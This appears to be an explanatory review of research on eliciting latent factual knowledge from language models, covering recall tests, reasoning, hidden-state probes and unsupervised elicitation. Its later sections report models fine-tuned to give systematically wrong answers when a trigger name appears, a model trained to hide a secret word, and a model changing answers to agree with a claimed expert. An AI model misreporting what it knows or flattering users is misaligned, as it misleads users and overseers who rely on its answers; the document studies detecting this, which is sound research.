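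Here h(t) is the rate at which the model learns the remaining terms at time t, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, and each x is a property of the term. Three of the properties measure how common the term is, including how often its code appears in medical articles. With these held constant, latent knowledge multiplied the rate of learning by 2.72 (2.6 in the paper's text). The effect changed from pass to pass, so this figure is an average over all of training.

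Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but its ratio isn't directly comparable with the 2.42 for the second strongest, the number of diseases linked to a term. The first ratio compares having latent knowledge with not having it, while the second is for an increase of one standard deviation. Article counts are also an imperfect proxy for Llama's training data. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that research on this kind of gap rarely checks what was in the model's training data.

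Learning a fact in training doesn't show that the model had already stored it, because the training data contained the answers and the model also learned most of the terms that lacked latent knowledge. Better evidence comes from 379 Gene Ontology terms that the model got wrong at first and that the researchers left out of training. The model gave the right code for 22 of these at some point while it trained on other terms. The rate was 13.67 times as high for terms with latent knowledge as for terms without it (95% confidence interval 4.39 to 42.59), and the model almost never gave the right code for terms without it.

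The training data didn't include these codes, so training can hardly have taught them to the model. It seems to have made a code that was already among the model's likely answers its top answer. The improvement may not have lasted, since the count includes any term the model answered correctly after even one of the 20 passes.

The fine-tuning study by Gekhman and colleagues gives similar evidence for ordinary facts. PaLM 2 was trained on a mixture of other facts, and training was stopped at its best point. The model then correctly answered 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown test questions, which it had previously got right only in random sampling, and 1.8% of the Unknown ones. A right answer among the samples is therefore some evidence that the model holds the fact. But the model still got about six out of seven WeaklyKnown questions wrong, so the category probably includes many lucky guesses, or facts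 stored too weakly for this training to reach.

How fast a model learns a fact is an indirect sign of whether it had already stored it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* suggests a possibly sharper test. The researchers trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. When they updated only the attention layers, the model correctly answered 94.6% of the known facts it had trained on and 1.0% of the unknown ones. When they updated every layer, it also learned 94.6% of the unknown facts. Training only the attention layers seems to teach a model how to answer without adding many new facts, so if this training corrects a wrong answer, the model probably already held the fact. The study left out MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, for which this test would be most useful.

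## Can another prompt, or reasoning before answering, reach what was missed?

Further training can bring out facts that a model's answers didn't show, but it changes the weights. A tester can avoid this by changing the prompt or letting the model reason before it answers. Calderon and colleagues tried both on 13 models. One of their questions was which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but not the band when asked about the club.

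### Some context or every question

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks test whether a model encodes this fact. In one, the model is given the article up to the words "along with bassist" and continues it. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence, because assistant-tuned models may continue a text without stating the fact. Four more questions come without the article. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two are reversed, naming the bassist and asking for the band. These four also have multiple-choice versions.

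Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. A question's grade g is the share of right answers, leaving out the few that the grader could not call right or wrong. The definitions are then:

- encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article
- known: g > 0.5 on all four questions without it

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in some context, but as known only if it succeeds on every question. This difference alone widens the gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even if the questions were no harder for it without the article.

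Repeating the four questions with reasoning switched on gives five profiles. These are the percentages of facts in each:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
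| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall 34% of the facts even though it encodes them, and Gemini-3-Pro 26%. (The paper gives this range as both 26–34% and 25–33%.)

Recall improved a great deal with size in the Gemma models, with failures falling from about 91% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily get better at recall, because recall failures rose from 13% to 32% between the same two models. But the largest model also had far more encoded facts to fail on.

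### Does the article give the answer away?

The encoding figures are reliable only if the article test is. If the text before the gap lets a model work out the answer, the test counts facts the model never stored as encoded, and any of these that the model then fails to give look like recall failures.

As precautions, the researchers kept the answer out of the text and turned reasoning off, so the model could not work it out in writing. Gemini-2.5-Pro also screened the facts for answers that a reader could guess. Its instructions exclude "Chinese cuisine", for example, after a sentence that gives a dish's name in Chinese. Only 36% of the candidates passed the last round of checks. Encoding stayed close to saturated in the strongest models when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

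These precautions work well against lucky guesses but less well against plausible ones, because a model that makes the same plausible guess every time will pass a threshold of 0.99. One of the paper's examples of a non-trivial question is what condition caused Erika Nordby, a Canadian child, to go two hours without a heartbeat before she revived. The answer is hypothermia, which many people with some medical knowledge would guess.

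Gemma3-1B passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so a small model evidently can't infer much from the text. But a large model can infer more from the same text, and the study has no control for this, such as articles about events after the training data ends. The encoding rates of 95–98% for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

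Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Most of its failures on rare facts therefore seem to be failures of recall, unless inference from the article inflated the encoding figure for rare facts in particular.

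Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded close to the article with more conversational ones in 104 tests and found that the wording had no significant effect. Answers about individual facts may still have switched between right and wrong, but rewording doesn't seem to bring out many more facts overall.

Reversing the question mattered more. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reversed ones for 74.0%. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. The researchers conclude that the "Reversal Curse" is a failure of recall, because the models recognise answers they can't produce.

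A model choosing from a list of bands can check each one in the direct order, by testing whether Bobby Paterson fits as the bassist of Love and Money. This requires only the direct fact, so a correct choice doesn't necessarily show that the model stores a link from Paterson to the band.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, some of them in one direction only. Ordinary next-word training left accuracy on the missing direction near zero. Training the models to fill in hidden words raised it to 86% for BERT-Large and 45% for Gemma-3 4B on facts about fictional celebrities, but only if the training sometimes hid the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries.

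The model may therefore fail some of WikiProfile's reversed questions because it never stored the fact in that direction, rather than because it can't recall it. This probably doesn't explain every failure, since facts from Wikipedia are often stated in both directions on the web.

### A hint of one token

A hint much smaller than a whole article can also correct errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the right answer, after a few-shot prompt, and let them continue. They tested 16 models on three sets of English questions, leaving out single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. A random first token lowered accuracy.

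Some of these corrections must come from information in the hint. For example, "Mel" would considerably narrow down the inventor of the Dewey decimal system. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested. The hint also fixed nearly a third of the errors in which the right token had ranked below the model's top thousand, where the model may have had little to recall.

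To test whether a right first token helped a model recognize the answer or simply gave it information, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that led to the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently. When they reasoned before answering, they also solved most of the corrected errors in at least some attempts. This is good evidence that the models had stored many of these answers, but the share of errors corrected overstates how many.

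### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't require the tester to know the answer, as supplying the first token does. In WikiProfile, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but didn't directly know, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it shrank the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

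GPT-5 and Gemini gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned. Calderon and colleagues therefore rule out more varied answers, with more of them right by chance, as the main reason reasoning helped these models. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning. When told to think step by step, they got more questions right at least once in eight tries, but fewer right nearly every time. For models like these, a reasoning prompt may help little more than extra attempts would.

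It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with a question that takes only one fact to answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose reasoning they could switch on and off.

One explanation is extra computation. A model does a limited amount of work on each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more steps in which to find the fact. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. These are the accuracies for a single answer:

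| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

(The last row leaves out 25 and 39 of the 1,000 questions in each set, so the comparison is approximate.)

Meaningless filler text produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Writing "Let me think." once did worse than repeating it, so the benefit doesn't come only from switching on the reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

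Filler did worse than real reasoning when the researchers sampled up to 100 answers and counted a question as solved if any was right, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too. They propose factual priming as the explanation, meaning that stating related facts makes the right one easier to recall. To test this, they extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that restated the question or linked it to an answer, and gave the model the rest with its reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than filler of the same length.

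When asked to name the 10th king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla without reasoning and named the seventh king with filler. After a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. The list may have helped partly by ruling out nine candidates, but Birendra's name still had to come from the model's weights.

Priming may lead to wrong answers, because the model writes the facts itself and some are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and found a much smaller difference. They didn't insert false facts into otherwise sound reasoning, which would have better tested whether false facts cause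 wrong answers.

### Priming compared with demonstrations

Demonstrations also put facts before the answer, but in a fixed prompt these facts are about other subjects. A list of Nepal's kings helps a model recall another king of Nepal, while Einstein's birth year is little help in recalling Grünberg's. Priming with related facts can help even when the question is already clear, but demonstrations mainly clarify the question. This would explain why ten demonstrations barely improved BERT's ranking of answers of the right type.

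Demonstrations can't provide the same extra computation either, because a model that reads from left to right processes them before it reaches the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested filler on tasks with intermediate steps, such as addition, using five demonstrations that also contained filler. Filler between the question and the answer helped some open models, but filler before the question did not.

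False facts can do harm both in the demonstrations and in what the model writes during the test, as the wrong birth years did in the list of Nobel laureates. A tester can check only the demonstrations in advance.

A fixed prompt could still use priming if its demonstrations stated some related facts before each answer, so that the model would do the same for a new question. Some evidence suggests that writing out knowledge first helps. In *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a prompting method of this kind, RECITE, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 51.6% to 57.4%, though every prompt in the study also contained some retrieved facts.

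One method trains a model to write connecting facts, which a second, frozen model uses to answer questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 40.9%. On TriviaQA it reached only 54.0%. Because the second model is frozen, the improvement must come from the added facts. But the training reward, as described, doesn't stop the first model from including the answer in those facts, so the second model may only have to copy it.

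### Training a model to recall

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason its way to facts it had stored. The model wrote some reasoning and an answer to each TriviaQA question, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to the answer alone. An exact match earned 1, an answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and a badly formatted answer lost 0.1. These are its scores on test questions, by a measure that looks for the right answer within the model's reply:

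| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The TriviaQA score rose much more by exact match, from 36.5% to 63.6%, so a good part of that gain comes from better formatting. The smaller gains on other datasets suggest that some of the improvement is specific to TriviaQA. It's also unclear whether the model learned to search its memory more thoroughly, because its average reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner.

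Training can improve recall without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct immediate answers and removed test questions about facts from the training set. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points. The prompt had no demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from the models learning what kind of answer counts as correct in the dataset, which a few examples could also have shown.

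Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions the model first got wrong, training fixed about half of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. The model may still be able to produce a correct answer that never appeared in the samples, since an answer with a 1% chance would be missing from all 128 about 28% of the time. Some of the fixes could also come from better guessing. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5% accuracy, training made almost no difference.

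Some training can make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on questions from one field lowered its exact-match score on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover other facts, so they can't show that the model still held the TriviaQA answers it no longer gave. But the result is another reason not to treat a lower score after assistant training as proof that the model has lost facts.

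### One fixed prompt and an immediate answer

An ordinary few-shot test covers each fact once, usually in one direction, and its demonstrations encourage the model to answer immediately. A list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" leaves no room for reasoning. For GPT-5, the 34% recall failure rate overstates what such a test would miss, because it includes facts the model fails to recall only when the question is reversed. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it encoded, and a few-shot test would record facts like these as absent.

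The likely cause of a wrong answer also depends on the model. GPT-5 had encoded nearly nine in ten of the WikiProfile facts it got wrong without reasoning, while Gemma3-1B had encoded about one in seven of those it got wrong. When a frontier model fails on a Wikipedia fact, a tester can reasonably suspect a recall problem, but a very small model has more likely never stored the fact.

If the model can reason, it makes sense to ask each question twice with the same demonstrations, once for an immediate answer and once for an answer after reasoning, and to report both scores. The difference between the scores reflects inference and guessing as well as recall, because reasoning can help with all three. Asking a third time, with filler in place of the reasoning, would show how much of the difference comes from extra computation alone.

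## Are classifiers trained on hidden states a truer reading than prompts?

A model's answers can mislead a tester if the model fails to recall a fact or if its training has taught it to answer wrongly. A hidden-state probe doesn't depend on those answers, and Gekhman and colleagues' probe outperformed the output probabilities. But a probe also has to be trained, and it can learn something other than its intended task.

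### From labelled sentences to a truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on labelled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and saved the hidden state at the final full stop, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at each of the 32 layers. For each layer they then fitted a separate probe:

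p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the training sentences, and w is a list of 4,096 weights, called a truth direction. Training adjusts w to make p high for true sentences and low for false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. The usual score is again the chance that a true sentence gets a higher p than a false one, and guessing scores 0.5.

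Probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. This would happen if a probe detected only whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

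A high score therefore shows only that the hidden states contain something that correlates with the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's limitations. The two most relevant here are that the probe may have learned the task largely on its own, and that the model may never use the information the probe finds.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for the first problem. The tester trains a second probe on the same hidden states with random labels. In a test of grammar, for example, every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

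selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 95% right on the real labels and 90% right on random labels, it can learn almost any labelling of the hidden states, so the 95% is weak evidence of what the model knows.

The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, because a probe can't predict a fresh coin toss for each new sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them to positions. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control, by 0.28 on average in Llama 3.1 8B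 and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

To test a probe for facts, a tester could give each country a random label. This would show whether the probe can score well by memorising which countries appear mostly in true sentences, much as learned prompts picked up common answers.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real labels, although another check in the same paper had found it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. Hidden states usually identify the word, and in this control the word determines the label.

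### Removing what the probe found

Interventions address the second problem. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's predictions change. It found that a probe can read a property very accurately even if the model doesn't use the property to make predictions. Matsutani and colleagues ran this kind of test when they erased fruit maps.

The result depends on how precisely the method removes the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared two newer, more precise methods with INLP, which trains and removes one probe after another. In two of three cases, removing random directions reduced the model's performance more than removing the property with INLP. This never happened with the newer methods, so a property may appear unused only because the removal method was too imprecise.

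Researchers can also push the hidden states along a truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama-3.1-8B and about 1,000 factual questions, and measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions that identified only one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, but a direction that identified every kind lowered it by 0.07, so the direction that generalised best did not help the model answer. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 improves the odds of the right answer by only about 5%.

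### A probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. A probe then turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

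L = average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. With that term alone, the probe could give 0.5 to everything. The second term penalises this, because it is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05.

The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test. That uses a little information from the labels, though they also describe a way to avoid it.

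These are averages over ten datasets and five models:

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, no demonstrations | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Same, adjusted to give each answer half the time | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was more accurate than the model's own answers and varied less with the wording of the prompt, but it missed much of what a probe trained on labels could detect. Most of the datasets test classification or reading comprehension rather than recall of stored facts, and the comparison didn't include a few-shot prompt with correct examples.

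The researchers then put questions with wrong answers in front of the real one, which amounts to a few-shot prompt with false demonstrations. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were robust to the false answers, so the result depends largely on UnifiedQA. This model has one part that reads the question and another that writes the answer, and CCS used the reading part. The false answers may have reduced accuracy at a later stage, as they did in the late layers of GPT-J.

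### Truth, or what Alice thinks

The method assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so too. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

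The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to about 50%. Many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. CCS then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. In another test, the prompt gave only her general position. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and nearly half of them learned her opinion on the questions that position affected.

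The prompts were rather leading. One said that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, and with an instruction-tuned model, her opinion had to be repeated several times before the effect was similarly clear. Still, the experiments show that a probe trained without labels finds whatever feature stands out most. The hidden states also encoded the reviews' sentiment, so the probe failed by picking out the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the opinion of a character it is simulating.

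### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the model with "Bob" in the prompt learned to answer as though the question were about the Eastern hemisphere.

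The researchers trained probes only on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the right answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

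Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but those in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when it was trained on all the data, which is how its inventors meant it to be trained.

Someone who tested one of these models only with "Bob" in the prompt would have concluded that it didn't know where cities are. When a model has been trained to misreport, a wrong answer is evidence of that training and almost no evidence of what the weights store. More demonstrations might not help, since they could make Bob's rule clearer.

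The 89% result is weaker evidence about factual recall than it appears, because the models barely learned Bob's mistakes on the questions about capitals and authors, leaving almost no gap to recover. The hemisphere questions are better evidence, with 92% of the gap recovered on the hard ones. But they are worded as "Does Bob think that" the city is in the Northern hemisphere, so a model that has learned what Bob thinks could answer correctly without misreporting anything. Changing the name to Alice also gets the right answer without a probe, but in practice a tester may not know which word to change.

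Probes don't catch every kind of misreporting either. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well, so the hidden states did contain the information, but a probe needed examples of this behaviour to find it.

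Prompts can also reveal information that a model was trained to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Both prompting and methods that read the hidden states recovered the word.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

Reading the hidden states doesn't remove the effect of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, researchers changed the form of true and false statements by adding typos, translating them or reordering them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

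perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and u₁ to u_N are the tokens themselves. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable.

On Llama 3.1 8B, probes and a six-example true-or-false prompt all scored at least 0.96 on simple factual statements in their original wording. All of them got worse as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a small neural-network probe and −0.64 for the prompt. The prompt therefore lost accuracy about one and a half times as fast as the linear probe. But the probes' advantage may not last as models grow, because the neural-network probe was least robust on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the prompt became slightly more robust with size.

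The researchers trained new probes for each altered version, so their results show that the separation between true and false had itself weakened. It weakened about as much on exam questions that the model normally answers correctly. This differs from the failure that Poulis and colleagues saw, in which a probe trained on one kind of sentence broke down on another. Negation, for instance, did no harm to probes trained on negated sentences.

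The study concludes that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. Another possible explanation is that a typo in a person's name stops a model from recognising whom the statement is about, so it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it. Either way, a low probe score on oddly worded statements is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

### Descriptions in words

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Some researchers instead pass the hidden states to a second language model, which describes them or answers questions about them. However, its output may come from its own knowledge rather than from the hidden states.

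Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original text. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3, the better method and the text-only model both averaged 64% correct. On Ministral, the text-only model did better, with 68% against 61%.

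They then trained models on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model couldn't know. Both methods got 0% right. In a version with enough data to train a linear probe, the probe averaged 25%, against 10% for chance. So the hidden states contained some of the information that the descriptions missed.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, got better results by training the describing model on more varied tasks. They used a similar test with invented people but real foods, sports and countries. Their method got about 14% right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, although the prompt contained only the person's name. This shows that descriptions can contain something the input doesn't. But the fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly, so an ordinary prompt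 recovered far more. (They fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions, another sign of how much the form of a question matters.)

A newer approach checks a description of a hidden state by trying to reconstruct the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pair of models for this, one that writes the description in English and one that attempts the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the second model of a released pair to compare descriptions. The model ranked the original description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the original by a single false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from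 chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. A description can evidently identify the right hidden state and still be unreliable about a particular fact, such as a birth year.

### Errors that a probe removes, and errors it adds

Prompts and probes can both make a model seem to know things that came from the labelled examples. The risk may be greater for probes, which are usually trained on far more examples. Both methods can also miss facts when the wording is unfamiliar, or pick up the view of someone mentioned in the text instead of what the model has stored.

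A model may hold a fact but, when prompted, answer in the wrong format, favour "True" whatever the statement, fail to recall the fact in time or give a wrong answer that its training rewarded. A probe can avoid all of these errors, at least when its training examples resemble the case being tested.

But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and its result depends on the layer. It also needs access to hidden states, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. A probe that ranks 1939 first for Grünberg's birth year doesn't show that the model can produce the date, whereas the model's answering "1939" when asked does. A probe is more useful after a wrong answer, when the tester wants to know whether the model might hold the fact anyway.

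## Does few-shot prompting work where nobody can label the examples?

A tester can write correct demonstrations about Nobel laureates because their birth years are easy to look up. But if a model knows more than the people testing it, nobody could write demonstrations with reliably correct answers for the questions that matter most, or check the model's answers to them.

*retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the problem, a homework exercise in Ancient Greek. Greek accents change with the neighbouring words, and Claude Opus 4.6 adjusted only some of them when it filled in the blanks. It evidently knew the rules, because it got the accents right when it translated the same passage from English. The challenge was for people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer out of it. A little over 20 people tried, and nobody using Opus 4.6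 succeeded. Most had the model check its own work or pick the best of many attempts, which seemed to do worse on average than simply asking. Someone who knew Greek could get the right answer by repeatedly prodding the model about accents, but the entrants didn't know that accents were the problem. (The next model, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise when allowed to reason.)

Researchers have built few-shot prompts without correct labels by letting the model label the examples itself or by labeling them at random.

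### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label its own examples. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

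The sum measures how predictable the labels are, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The rules for contradictions are simple. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and A and B can't each be better than the other.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
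3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table shows the scores for three ways of labelling the examples. The probabilities are invented, and α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
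|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The first two labellings are equally consistent, since the second simply treats "harmless" as if it meant "harmful". Only the model's understanding of the word makes the first one score higher. The third scores highest of all, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem too. Maximising the score left many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes them directly:

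1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, put the labelled ones before it in a prompt, and give it the label the model finds most probable.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if they raise the score. If they lower it by an amount d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T).
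5. Repeat from step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. At the first step, the algorithm has about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 2%. It can also relabel earlier examples, which lets it recover from a bad start. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

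### Results close to those with correct labels

The labelled examples can go into a long few-shot prompt or serve as training data. These are the accuracies of Llama models fine-tuned on them, next to those of a probe trained by contrast-consistent search, which also needs no labels:

| Task | Trained on benchmark or human labels | Trained on ICM labels | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
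| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
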